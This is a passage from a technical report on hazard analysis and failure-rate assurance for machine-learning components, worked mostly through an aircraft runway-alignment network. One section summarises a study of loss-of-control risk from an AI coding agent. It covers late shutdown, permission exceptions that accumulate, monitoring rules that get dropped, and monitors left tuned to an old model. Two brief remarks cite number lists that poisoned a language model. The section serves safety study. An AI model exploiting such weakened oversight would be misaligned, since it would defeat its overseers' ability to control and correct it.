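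However, the recommended action might make proofs about the network impractical. The network's makers shrank the images so that they could examine it with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. A grid four times as fine in each direction would have 2,048 inputs instead of 128. The team would then have to weigh better performance at night against weaker evidence about the network in general.

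The scores themselves are less trustworthy, because multiplying severity, occurrence and detection ratings can rank a moderate failure above a catastrophic one. A catastrophic failure that is very rare but impossible to detect scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, while a moderate failure rated 5 in every column scores 125. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic does not let engineers offset a failure's severity with its rarity.

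*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications (2022)* gives the example of a cancer-imaging model that looks for lesions in a scan. A mistake scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity, and 10 for detection because staff would probably not notice it. Multiplying these scores gives 240. The direction of the detection scale can cause confusion. *Beyond the ML Model (2023)*, which applies FMEA to the development of image generators, gives the highest detection score to the failures that are hardest to detect, as is usual. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm (2022)* reverses the scale, so the same mistake would score 1 for detection and 24 overall.

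Some of the template's countermeasures also match their failure modes only loosely. Schmitt and colleagues recommend recording every transformation to counter inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of what to extract from the raw data). These records help a team find the mistake later but do not prevent it.

The 2025 paper left demonstrating the method to future work. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, report applying it to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They wrote new scoring criteria for machine learning because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous, and added a step for constructing the correct answers used in training.

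### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf rejects FMEA for assessing AI systems, and her reasons are more fundamental. She makes two main arguments in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote in 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits and which reappeared as a preprint in 2026.

FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where people know what each part should do and have measured how often it breaks. Software failures are systematic, so a search for randomly failing parts will not uncover the design problems that cause them. Khlaaf adds that the term "software FMEA" may have misled AI researchers, because it usually refers to industrial controllers and programmable chips, which are much closer to hardware.

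She also argues that FMEA looks at parts one by one and so misses failures of the whole system. A language model might work as specified and still harm people because of how a company uses it. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for hardware, but she wants engineers to start from the hazards of the complete system, as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E does, and to use FMEA only within that larger assessment.

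The argument about random failures mostly doesn't apply to process FMEA, which analyses steps of work, because steps don't wear out. Process FMEA is designed to catch systematic mistakes, such as a routine that wrongly scales every image in a data set. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* defines a failure mode as a way in which a "function or step can go wrong", with no mention of wear. The ECSS handbook does the same for functions, and it treats the software version of FMEA as valid for machine learning.

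The objection still partly applies to the occurrence score. A factory repeats a step such as welding thousands of times, so its engineers can count the bad welds. A development team may train the final version of a network only once, so it has no such count and its occurrence score is an opinion about a single event.

The argument about whole systems is harder to answer. A table of training steps can show that the night images are poor, but only the hazard assessment can show that poor estimates at night will run an aeroplane off the runway. Schmitt et al. (2025) acknowledge that their method is not a stand-alone tool, and Schmitt et al. (2026) add a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses system-level hazards. This is close to the order of work that Khlaaf recommends.

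The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the exercise. Khlaaf distinguishes methods that identify risks from good development practice, which reduces them, and wants such practice to cover where data comes from and how it is handled. A process FMEA of training would fit well under good development practice.

Even when it follows a hazard analysis, an FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. The 37 potential failures in the 2025 paper can form 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three, too many for a team to discuss. These would still leave out some harmful combinations whose parts don't look like failures individually, such as the number lists that made a language model answer in German.

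## How can analysis find failures that arise from interaction?

Safety researchers have long shared Khlaaf's complaint that FMEA looks at parts one by one. Two theories of accidents, one from sociology and one from engineering, explain why parts that each work can together cause a disaster. The engineering theory led to a method of analysis that starts from the behaviour of the whole system.

### Perrow and Leveson on accidents

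The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one event quickly follows another and people have little chance to stop the process or substitute something else.

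A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so its staff usually have time to fix problems. A nuclear plant has complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow concluded that small failures in such a plant will eventually combine into a serious accident, and that extra safety devices can make this worse by adding interactions. On the aircraft used for Malaysia Airlines flight 124, for example, spare accelerometers made it acceptable to keep flying with a broken one, and four years later the software started using the broken one again.

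Engineers can use Perrow's theory to identify which systems to worry about, but not to find the dangerous combinations. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on separately written programs, treats the problem as one of design. She argues that an accident can occur without any component failing, when every part meets its specification but the specifications together allow something dangerous. In the 1993 Warsaw overrun, for example, no part had broken and the software met its requirements, but the spoilers and reversers deployed too late.

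Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Software, pilots, managers and regulators all have to keep a process within safe limits, and an accident means their control was inadequate. On this view, a very reliable component can still contribute to an accident. An accident in which every component meets its specification is an emergent failure at the system level.

### STPA on the runway system

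Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases before they happen. The analysis below illustrates STPA using the runway alignment system, in which a learned perception function feeds a controller. This analysis is not part of the study by Paul and colleagues.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here death or injury and damage to the aeroplane. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. One hazard is that the aeroplane strays too far from the centre line while rolling at speed. Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, which in this case requires the aeroplane to stay within a stated distance of the line. If the aeroplane breaks that constraint, a second one requires the system to detect the deviation and correct it in time.

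The next step is to diagram the control structure. The flight management system is the controller. It calculates the aeroplane's position using feedback from the three perception units and other sensors, then sends steering commands to the autopilot, which moves the aeroplane. The networks control nothing, but the commands depend on their outputs. In the supervised version, a pilot sits above the flight management system and can override it. Above the pilot are the airline, which decides where crews may use the system, and the developers, who chose the training images.

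Analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways, which the table applies to the command "steer left". The last column gives a loss scenario, which explains how the unsafe action could come about, and none of the four scenarios involves anything breaking.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
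|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The aeroplane drifts right and no command follows | A wet runway looks unusual, so the input filters in all three units reject the images |
| Provided when it is dangerous | The aeroplane is on the line and the command sends it left | A long shadow shifts all three estimates the same way, so they agree |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command comes after the aeroplane has drifted too far | The estimates disagree, and the system waits for more images before it acts |
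| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Steering continues after the aeroplane has crossed the line | Each estimate is correct for its image, but the image is already old |

The last scenario is easy to put into numbers. An aeroplane that rolls at 35 metres per second and points 3 degrees away from the line moves sideways at

35 × sin 3° ≈ 1.8 metres per second.

If processing takes one second, even a perfect estimate is off by 1.8 metres when the controller uses it. The usual accuracy test cannot detect this error because it compares each estimate with the aeroplane's position when the image was taken. The system's alarm is also late, because it sounds only after ten cycles of disagreement. If a cycle lasts one second and nobody corrects the heading, the aeroplane, moving at the same rate, drifts 18 metres sideways before the alarm sounds.

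Analysts must also ask why a safe command might not take effect, for instance because the autopilot is busy with another task. Finally, they turn the scenarios into requirements. Each estimate should include the time its image was taken, the controller should allow for the delay, and the alarm should sound before the aeroplane can leave the runway.

A careful analyst could have included the delay in a fault tree, but STPA makes the analyst consider timing for every command. STPA helps less with the network itself, because "a long shadow shifts the estimates" gives as little information about the cause inside the network as "robustness failure" did in the fault tree.

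### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

The best quantitative comparison concerns conventional software. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different technique on each system and wrote safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages.

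| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they measure how much each group wrote compared with the others. They do not show how many requirements every group missed. The STPA groups also took longer, and per minute they produced only about 10% more than the FMEA groups. Each combination of technique and system had only one group of beginners, so a strong group could have affected the result considerably.

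Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a study in which Leveson and others compared STPA with the ARP4761 process on an aircraft wheel brake. STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so a comparison by independent analysts would be stronger evidence.

The counts from FMEA and STPA are closer for learned components. *Beyond the ML Model* applied both methods to an image generator for artists, using workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators. For training data preparation, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For the generator combined with its text and image filters, FMEA produced 14 failure modes and STPA produced 16 unsafe control actions.

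The contents of the lists differed more than their lengths. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA counted the people who set the filters as controllers, so only it revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. However, the same lead researcher carried out all the analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced another.

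Most applications of STPA to learned components cover the component's operation but not its development. Of the 31 papers Qi and colleagues surveyed, only two modelled both. They propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which treats developers as controllers and shows the network's layers separately in the diagram. They tried it on a car's emergency brake that learns by trial and error, using a score called a reward. The unsafe control actions they identified included a developer specifying an incomplete reward, which might leave out a secondary goal, and a setting in an early layer that discards too much of the input.

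Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" while ordinary STPA does so only "partially", but they give no counts. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. Some of its remedies, such as more varied training data, are standard advice that a developer might follow without hazard analysis.

### STPA on an AI company's coding agent

The method can also cover an organisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. It reconstructs the company from public documents and defines six losses and eight hazards. The three controllers in the control structure are the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent.

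One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. In a linked unsafe control action, the safety staff shut the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output. This can happen because the staff recognise the need to shut it down but must wait for approval, or because the warning sits in a queue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that timing will be a particular problem with AI, since people may react much more slowly than the system they control.

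Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how normal variation in everyday work can add up. In one of the four patterns, engineers grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, drop monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review a growing number of changes with the same staff. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so several supposedly separate safeguards weaken together. Another pattern occurs suddenly, when the company installs a new model while its monitors are still adjusted to the old one.

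This resembles a common cause in a fault tree, except that nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees because these trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components. They did not try either method on the same company, so it is unclear how many of the eight hazards an FMEA would have missed. They also lacked the operating data to check whether any of the patterns occurs in practice.

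### Dependence on the analyst and the lack of probabilities

STPA leaves many decisions to judgement, such as where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They also warn that using a language model to propose loss scenarios may have skewed the selection. *Beyond the ML Model* similarly notes that its results would change with its assumptions. STPA also takes time and expertise. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and says that engineers use it mainly in fields where lives are at stake, such as aviation.

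FMEA depends on judgement too, so this is a reason to check the results rather than to avoid the method. The National Academies suggest that several teams write requirements independently, and regard good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. The overlap can even give a rough idea of what is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 in common. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

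20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about five remain. In practice both teams will find the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

STPA's lack of probabilities is harder to remedy. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, and it lists an unsafe control action whether it would occur daily or once in a century. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because likelihoods estimated from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". Without probabilities, an aircraft manufacturer cannot use STPA to show that a catastrophic condition stays below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This matters less for design errors, since a fault tree has no measured probability for them either. But if a project manager has 22 unsafe control actions and money to deal with five,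 STPA offers no help in choosing which five.

Some engineers combine the methods. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, a study on mobile robots used STPA with fault trees, and a study on ships added a technique for estimating human reliability.

### ISO 21448 and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

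A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system that arises, according to Bensalem and colleagues, from performance limitations or from incomplete or improper specification. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the insufficiency and so contributes to dangerous behaviour. If the runway networks misread long shadows, the insufficiency is present on every landing, and the triggering condition is a low sun that casts a shadow across the runway.

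An insufficiency and the condition that triggers it resemble the latent error and trigger of DO-178C, but an insufficiency need not result from a mistake. A system can have one even if its camera is as good as any on the market and its network is as accurate as its data allow. These terms therefore suit learned components better than those of IEC 61508, under which engineers must first decide whether something has failed.

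ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A landing on a dry runway at midday, which the developers have tested | A night landing, where tests have shown large errors |
| Unknown | An untested pattern of clouds that does no harm | An untested pattern of shadows that misleads all three networks |

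Developers must make both hazardous groups small enough. They can shrink the known group by improving the design or by restricting use, for example by forbidding night landings. They can shrink the unknown group by discovering the scenarios in it through analysis, testing and experience on the road. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known group, where they can deal with it.

Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so the standard requires acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is tolerable, and validation targets, which define the test results that would show a criterion has been met. Developers can stop testing once they meet the targets, but how much this shows about the risk depends on which tests they chose.

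The National Academies recommend starting with a catalogue that divides the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. Developers can then set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, so that good results in common scenarios do not hide bad results in rare ones. They may also add a novelty detector, which warns when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Tests of the detector are reliable only if the novelties the developers thought of are typical of those the system will encounter, and the National Academies point out that no one can check this before the system enters service.

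### Burton's causal model

ISO 21448 does not explain how an insufficiency gets into a trained network. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems extends the chain backwards into the data and the training. He adapts the dependability model that Laprie helped to write, in which a fault causes an error. With the runway system as an example, the chain has these steps:

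1. A cause in development: the training images contain few long shadows.
2. An insufficiency in the model: the network cannot tell the edge of a shadow from the painted line.
3. A triggering condition: a shadow lies along the runway during a landing.
4. A wrong output: the network reports the aeroplane several metres too far left.
5. A gap in the protection: no later check rejects the estimate.
6. An unsafe action: the aeroplane steers towards the edge.

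The chain shows where each countermeasure works. Design-time measures, such as better data, remove causes or reduce insufficiencies. Operation-time measures, such as plausibility checks, keep a wrong output from becoming an unsafe action. Burton's table for a pedestrian detector lists both kinds of measure for some problems and only one for others. When the detector misses pedestrians because it generalises badly, he lists both a balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors. When the surroundings have changed since training and the detector reports people who are not there, he lists only an operation-time measure, a check for unfamiliar inputs.

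Burton stresses that engineers must measure the effect of each check separately for each class of wrong output. Suppose that a network gives 1,000 wrong outputs, of which 900 are isolated and 100 come in unbroken runs. A check that rejects sudden jumps catches 99% of the isolated ones and none of the runs. It leaves

900 × 0.01 + 100 = 109

wrong outputs, and 92% of them are in runs. The check catches 89% overall, which sounds respectable, but the long runs that could steer an aeroplane off the runway all get through. Retraining the network to make fewer isolated mistakes would hardly help.

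To argue that the whole system is safe, Burton combines four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates, tests of specific weaknesses, the effect of operation-time checks and the effect of design-time measures. He thinks none of these is normally enough alone. Moving from the evidence to the conclusion still requires what he calls a "leap of faith", and combining evidence is meant to make it smaller.

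The model works best when engineers can name a cause. The runway network's night error has no confirmed cause, so the first two steps of its chain would be guesses. Combinations of causes are also hard to handle. Clarke and colleagues made a language model answer in German with two sets of number lists, neither of which had this effect alone. A table with one cause in each row would probably have missed this combination.

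### Automated search for failure sequences

Each of these methods depends on someone thinking of a scenario. A computer can instead search a simulator for sequences of events that end in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their height.

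*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that ACAS X bases its decisions on large cost tables that a computer calculated in advance. It is not a learned component, but like a neural network, it makes decisions that nobody wrote line by line. Lee and colleagues received the prototypes only as compiled programs, so their method had to work without access to their internal workings.

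The simulator contained two aircraft, each with its own copy of ACAS X. The starting positions came from a statistical model of American air traffic and were likely to lead to a conflict. The sensors had no noise. The pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. Apart from those responses, the search controlled how the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed. The aim was to find a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

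Unlikely manoeuvres can make almost any two aircraft collide, so the search had to look for the most probable route to a collision. Let xₜ be the pilots' manoeuvres at step t, sₜ the situation at that moment and p(xₜ | sₜ) how likely those manoeuvres are. The score of a simulated encounter is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if there is a near collision,

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if there is none,

where R is a fixed reward and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. The penalty d guides the search, since a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the encounters that end in a near collision, the most likely one scores highest.

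The program built a tree of possible manoeuvres. It returned most often to branches that had scored well, but also tried those it had explored less. It simulated 2,000 encounters from each of 100 starting positions and found 18 near collisions. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations from each starting position, it found 25. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time.

Few of the near collisions had a single cause. In one, ACAS X instructed the first aircraft to climb while it was above the second. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in height, so the first began its climb from below and moved towards the second. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available. The instruction was reasonable when issued, and the pilot followed it correctly.

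The three-aircraft search found a flaw that the designers already knew about. The systems coordinate in pairs which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages and get the same instruction, so they stay at similar heights as they converge. The development teams were working on a solution.

The search picked manoeuvres that would cause trouble, so the figure of 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. In nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, aircraft using a later prototype came this close about once in 5,700 encounters. Lee and colleagues judged most of the sequences very unlikely in real flight. They added that some were rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

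They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was to replace, and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. The search started from 2,700 positions and kept 27,000 sequences. In 28 of these, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, there were 39 such sequences. Developers could compare a retrained network with its predecessor in the same way, to find cases where only the new version fails.

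The search found no near collisions from the other 82 starting positions in the two-aircraft test. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible from those positions or the search missed them. A mathematical proof could show which is true, but usually only for a simplified model of the system. An empty search also cannot support a failure rate by the 3/t rule, because the program did not draw its inputs as they would occur in service. Nor does it provide evidence about events outside the simulator, such as noisy sensors or a pilot who ignores an instruction.

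Searching for failures of the runway system would be harder, because the simulator would have to produce camera images as well as positions and speeds. The search could vary the sun, clouds, wet patches and dirt on each lens, and look for the most probable combination that causes the system to steer the aeroplane off the runway. But a network may react to details that the simulator draws wrongly, so engineers would have to reproduce each sequence with real images before treating it as a known hazardous scenario.

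## Can a learned component be given a failure rate?

Aviation engineers include failure rates for hardware in their fault trees, but not for software. In August 2023, Pai asked a mailing list of safety engineers whether trained models should be an exception, in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. SAE International and EUROCAE were then drafting ARP6983, a standard for developing aircraft products that contain machine learning, and opinions differed on whether a trained model has failure modes and a failure rate. EASA accepted in its draft guidance that trained models have both, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

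EASA's final guidance, a concept paper from March 2024, still contains both positions. EASA writes that in ordinary systems only hardware fails at random, and that engineers do not quantify the reliability of software as such. A few pages later, it asks applicants to list a learned component's failure modes and, where the safety assessment needs numbers, to estimate the probability of each conservatively.

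The standard is late. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026.

### Is there a contradiction?

Daniels and Tudor deny that any software has a failure rate. They would give a program a reliability of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This is of little use for a learned component, because nearly every network misreads some images and would score 0, so an engineer could not tell a good network from a bad one.

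Pai has since defined a frozen model's probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, the sum that Bensalem and colleagues call G(N). This probability has a definite value only if engineers can specify how often each kind of input occurs, which Pai regards as a key part of defining the operating domain.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, reach a similar position starting from IEC 61508. They accept that software fails systematically, but argue that some systematic faults remain after development and that engineers can try to forecast how often the system will activate them. They consider forecasting especially reasonable for learned components, which probably have many remaining faults and for which good estimation methods exist.

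The argument applies to conventional software too, as Ladkin has long maintained, so Pai was right that EASA's two positions are inconsistent in principle. The practical difference is that a test with a few thousand images will reveal that a network misreads one image in 1,000, but no test will reveal that a flight control program fails once in a billion hours.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot deal with software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical methods could in theory deal with such software, but he describes their use for safety-related software as controversial.

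### From a test result to a failure probability

Kläs and colleagues show the calculation for a car's camera system that recognises stop signs. The dangerous failure is to miss a stop sign without warning the rest of the car. For illustration, they set a target of at most 0.002 such failures per sign and aim to demonstrate it with 99.99% confidence.

Suppose the developers test the network on 100,000 images of stop signs from German public roads. A network with a failure rate just above the target would overlook about 200 of the signs on average, but could overlook fewer by chance. To rule this out at the chosen confidence level, the developers can accept the network only if it overlooks fewer than 149.

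This assumes that the car never leaves Germany and that its stop signs never change. Let s be the probability that the car uses the network outside its intended scope, and let q be the upper limit on the failure probability from the test. Nobody can test every situation outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. The overall probability of a dangerous failure is then at most

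q(1 − s) + s.

If s is 0.0005, the test must show

q ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

Checks during operation make up for some of this. If a monitor catches 85 of 200 missed signs in a test, the developers can claim with the required confidence that it catches about 30% of missed signs. A satellite navigation receiver can also detect that the car has crossed the border. The last column of the table accounts for one wrong label in every 1,000 images.

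| What the calculation includes | Highest q allowed | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor for missed signs as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Satellite navigation as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Wrong labels have such a large effect because Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each one hides a real failure. With the test alone, the developers may then accept fewer than 64 misses instead of 149.

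The method works for a target of 0.002, but by the same formula it would not work for 10⁻⁹. Even with a perfect network, the probability s would have to be below 10⁻⁹, after allowing for any detection, and the test set could contain no more than one wrong label in a billion. The value of s usually comes partly from expert judgement.

More advanced detectors compare each new image with the training data and warn if it looks unfamiliar. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but doubt that engineers should count their benefit in a numerical argument. Engineers can't measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches without a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and no such sample exists.

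### Bounds from learning theory

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, would get the number from mathematics as well as from tests. Learning theory offers generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + f(H, D, δ).

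Here D is the training data and H is the set of models that training could have produced. The larger H is, the greater the risk that training picked a model that fits the examples by luck, and the larger f becomes. Kaindl and Kramer propose that developers use the bound in the hazard analysis and collect more training data if the bound is too high. They hope that learned components will eventually have better safety cases than today's conventional software, for which engineers usually calculate no probabilities.

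The runway network shows how far away that is. When H contains a finite number |H| of models and there are n independent training examples, a simple bound is

f = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The network has about 2,300 parameters. If each is stored as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2⁷³⁶⁰⁰ possible networks. With 179,327 training images and δ = 0.05, f is about 0.38. Even if the network made no unacceptable estimates on the training images, it could still make them on up to 38% of new images within the bound.

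Newer bounds are tighter, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that these bounds still differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude. The bounds are more useful for choosing between models, because a model with a lower bound also tends to have a lower error.

Returning for more data can also undermine the result. Kaindl and Kramer recommend adding unusual cases and near misses, and warn that the training data may then no longer have the same distribution as the data in service. Reusing a test set causes a different problem. Suppose that an unacceptable network has a 5% chance of passing a test. If a developer tries 20 such networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

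1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

### EASA's nine steps

EASA's concept paper gives one example of how an applicant might calculate a failure probability by combining measured performance with generalisation bounds. The list illustrates each step with the runway network.

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the learned part and the conventional processing around it. The network receives 128 grey values and produces a distance and a heading.
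2. List the failure modes. One is a distance estimate that is wrong by more than 3 metres.
3. Choose performance metrics and provisional limits. A suitable metric is the share of images with an error above 3 metres.
4. Translate the metric into a probability for the failure mode.
5. Estimate how much worse the network may perform on new data, and add a margin for this.
6. Repeat the translation with the margin included.
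7. Work out how later processing changes the probability. On the runway this would include the comparison of the three units.
8. Find out where the errors are unusually high and deal with those areas. The team might redesign the network for night landings or forbid them.
9. Write the resulting safety requirements.

Steps 4 to 6 are simple once the inputs are available. If the network misjudges 2 training images in 10,000, and a bound shows that it will misjudge at most 3 more in 10,000 on new data, the probability to use is 5 in 10,000 per image. If the margin is too large for the safety target, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's architecture.

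The choice of metric in step 3 matters. The runway network's makers reported mean squared errors, which put only a loose limit on how many errors are large. If the outputs are in metres and degrees, the night figure of 15.7 means that at most 15.7 / 10² ≈ 16% of the night images can have a distance error above 10 metres, since a larger share would push the average above 15.7. For errors above 3 metres, the same calculation gives more than 100%, which is no limit. The team would have to go back to the individual test results and count those errors.

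EASA cautions that these errors are averages. A failure probability of 0.001 per image could mean 0.001 in every kind of light. If a quarter of the images come from night landings, it could also mean that the network never fails by day and fails with probability 0.004 per image at night.

The calculation also leaves out part of what engineers do not know. EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data (such as sensor noise), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge (such as a part of the operating domain that the training data do not cover). A quantitative assessment must allow for sensor noise, but for gaps in the data EASA relies on its objectives for the development process. The calculated failure rate therefore depends on a judgement about the quality of that process, as the approval of conventional software does.

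EASA says in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis, as this method does, is "challenging" and needs further investigation, and it refers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. The agency also intends to start by accepting learned components only at assurance level C or below, where the relevant limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or higher, a much easier target than 10⁻⁹.

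EASA expected a research project called MLEAP to refine the part on generalisation bounds. The project covered generalisation, data completeness and robustness, according to a paper EASA wrote for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The agency published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. Its announcement describes new material on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but mentions no change to how failure probabilities are calculated (EASA, 2026).

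### A calculation for the runway network

Suppose that none of the 26,396 test images leads the runway network to an unacceptable estimate. This is generous, given the errors at night. The 3/t rule, with images in place of hours, gives 95% confidence that the probability of an unacceptable estimate is at most

3 / 26,396 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image.

At one image a second, there could be up to 0.41 unacceptable estimates per hour.

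Now suppose that the aeroplane has three units, each with a network that meets this bound, and follows any two that agree. To be cautious, count any two unacceptable estimates as agreeing. There are three possible pairs, so if the networks fail independently, the combined probability is at most about

3 × (1.1 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ per image.

If a tenth of each network's failures occur on images that defeat all three, the shared failures alone contribute

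0.1 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per image,

which is almost 300 times as much.

The aeroplane uses the system only after touchdown, while the FAA's limits are averages over the whole flight. The last column of the table assumes that each flight lasts two hours and ends with 30 seconds on the runway, so there are 15 images per flight hour.

| Arrangement | Limit per image | Limit per hour of use | Limit per flight hour |
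|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.41 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Three networks, independent failures | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three networks, a tenth of failures shared | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.041 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Incorrect steering is catastrophic, so the allowed rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Even if failures are independent, the resulting rate is about 600 times too high. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the evidence would be good enough only for a minor failure condition.

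A single bad estimate lasting one second would probably not steer the aeroplane off the runway, so the true risk of an accident may be much lower than these figures. To justify a lower figure, engineers would need to know how often several bad estimates occur in a row.

### Why consecutive images are not separate tests

The 3/t rule requires independent trials. Images taken one second apart during the same landing show the same runway in the same light, so a network that misreads one will often misread the next. Kläs and colleagues list this dependence, called autocorrelation, among the problems that can invalidate test results.

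Suppose that the test images came from runs of 100, and that a network gets either all the images in a run right or all of them wrong. There are then only about 264 independent trials, and the limit rises to

3 / 264 ≈ 1.1%.

This is a hundred times weaker than the figure for independent images. The real dependence probably lies between these extremes. Developers can reduce the problem by testing on more landings instead of taking more pictures of each. They should also keep all images from the test landings out of the training data, or a test image may be almost identical to a training image.

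Dependence matters again when the system is in use. Pai studies a camera-based emergency brake that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The aircraft may taxi at 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 metres per second every second. Reacting and stopping take

15.4 × 3 + 15.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 66 metres.

The system must detect signs from as far as 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise one. Downstream software then checks 12 images and confirms the sign if the network has detected it in enough of them.

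Pai starts from a safety target and derives the performance the network needs, the reverse of EASA's example. Losing the warning is a minor failure condition, because pilots should see the sign anyway. Pai's fault tree allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. He halves this because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, which in effect allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

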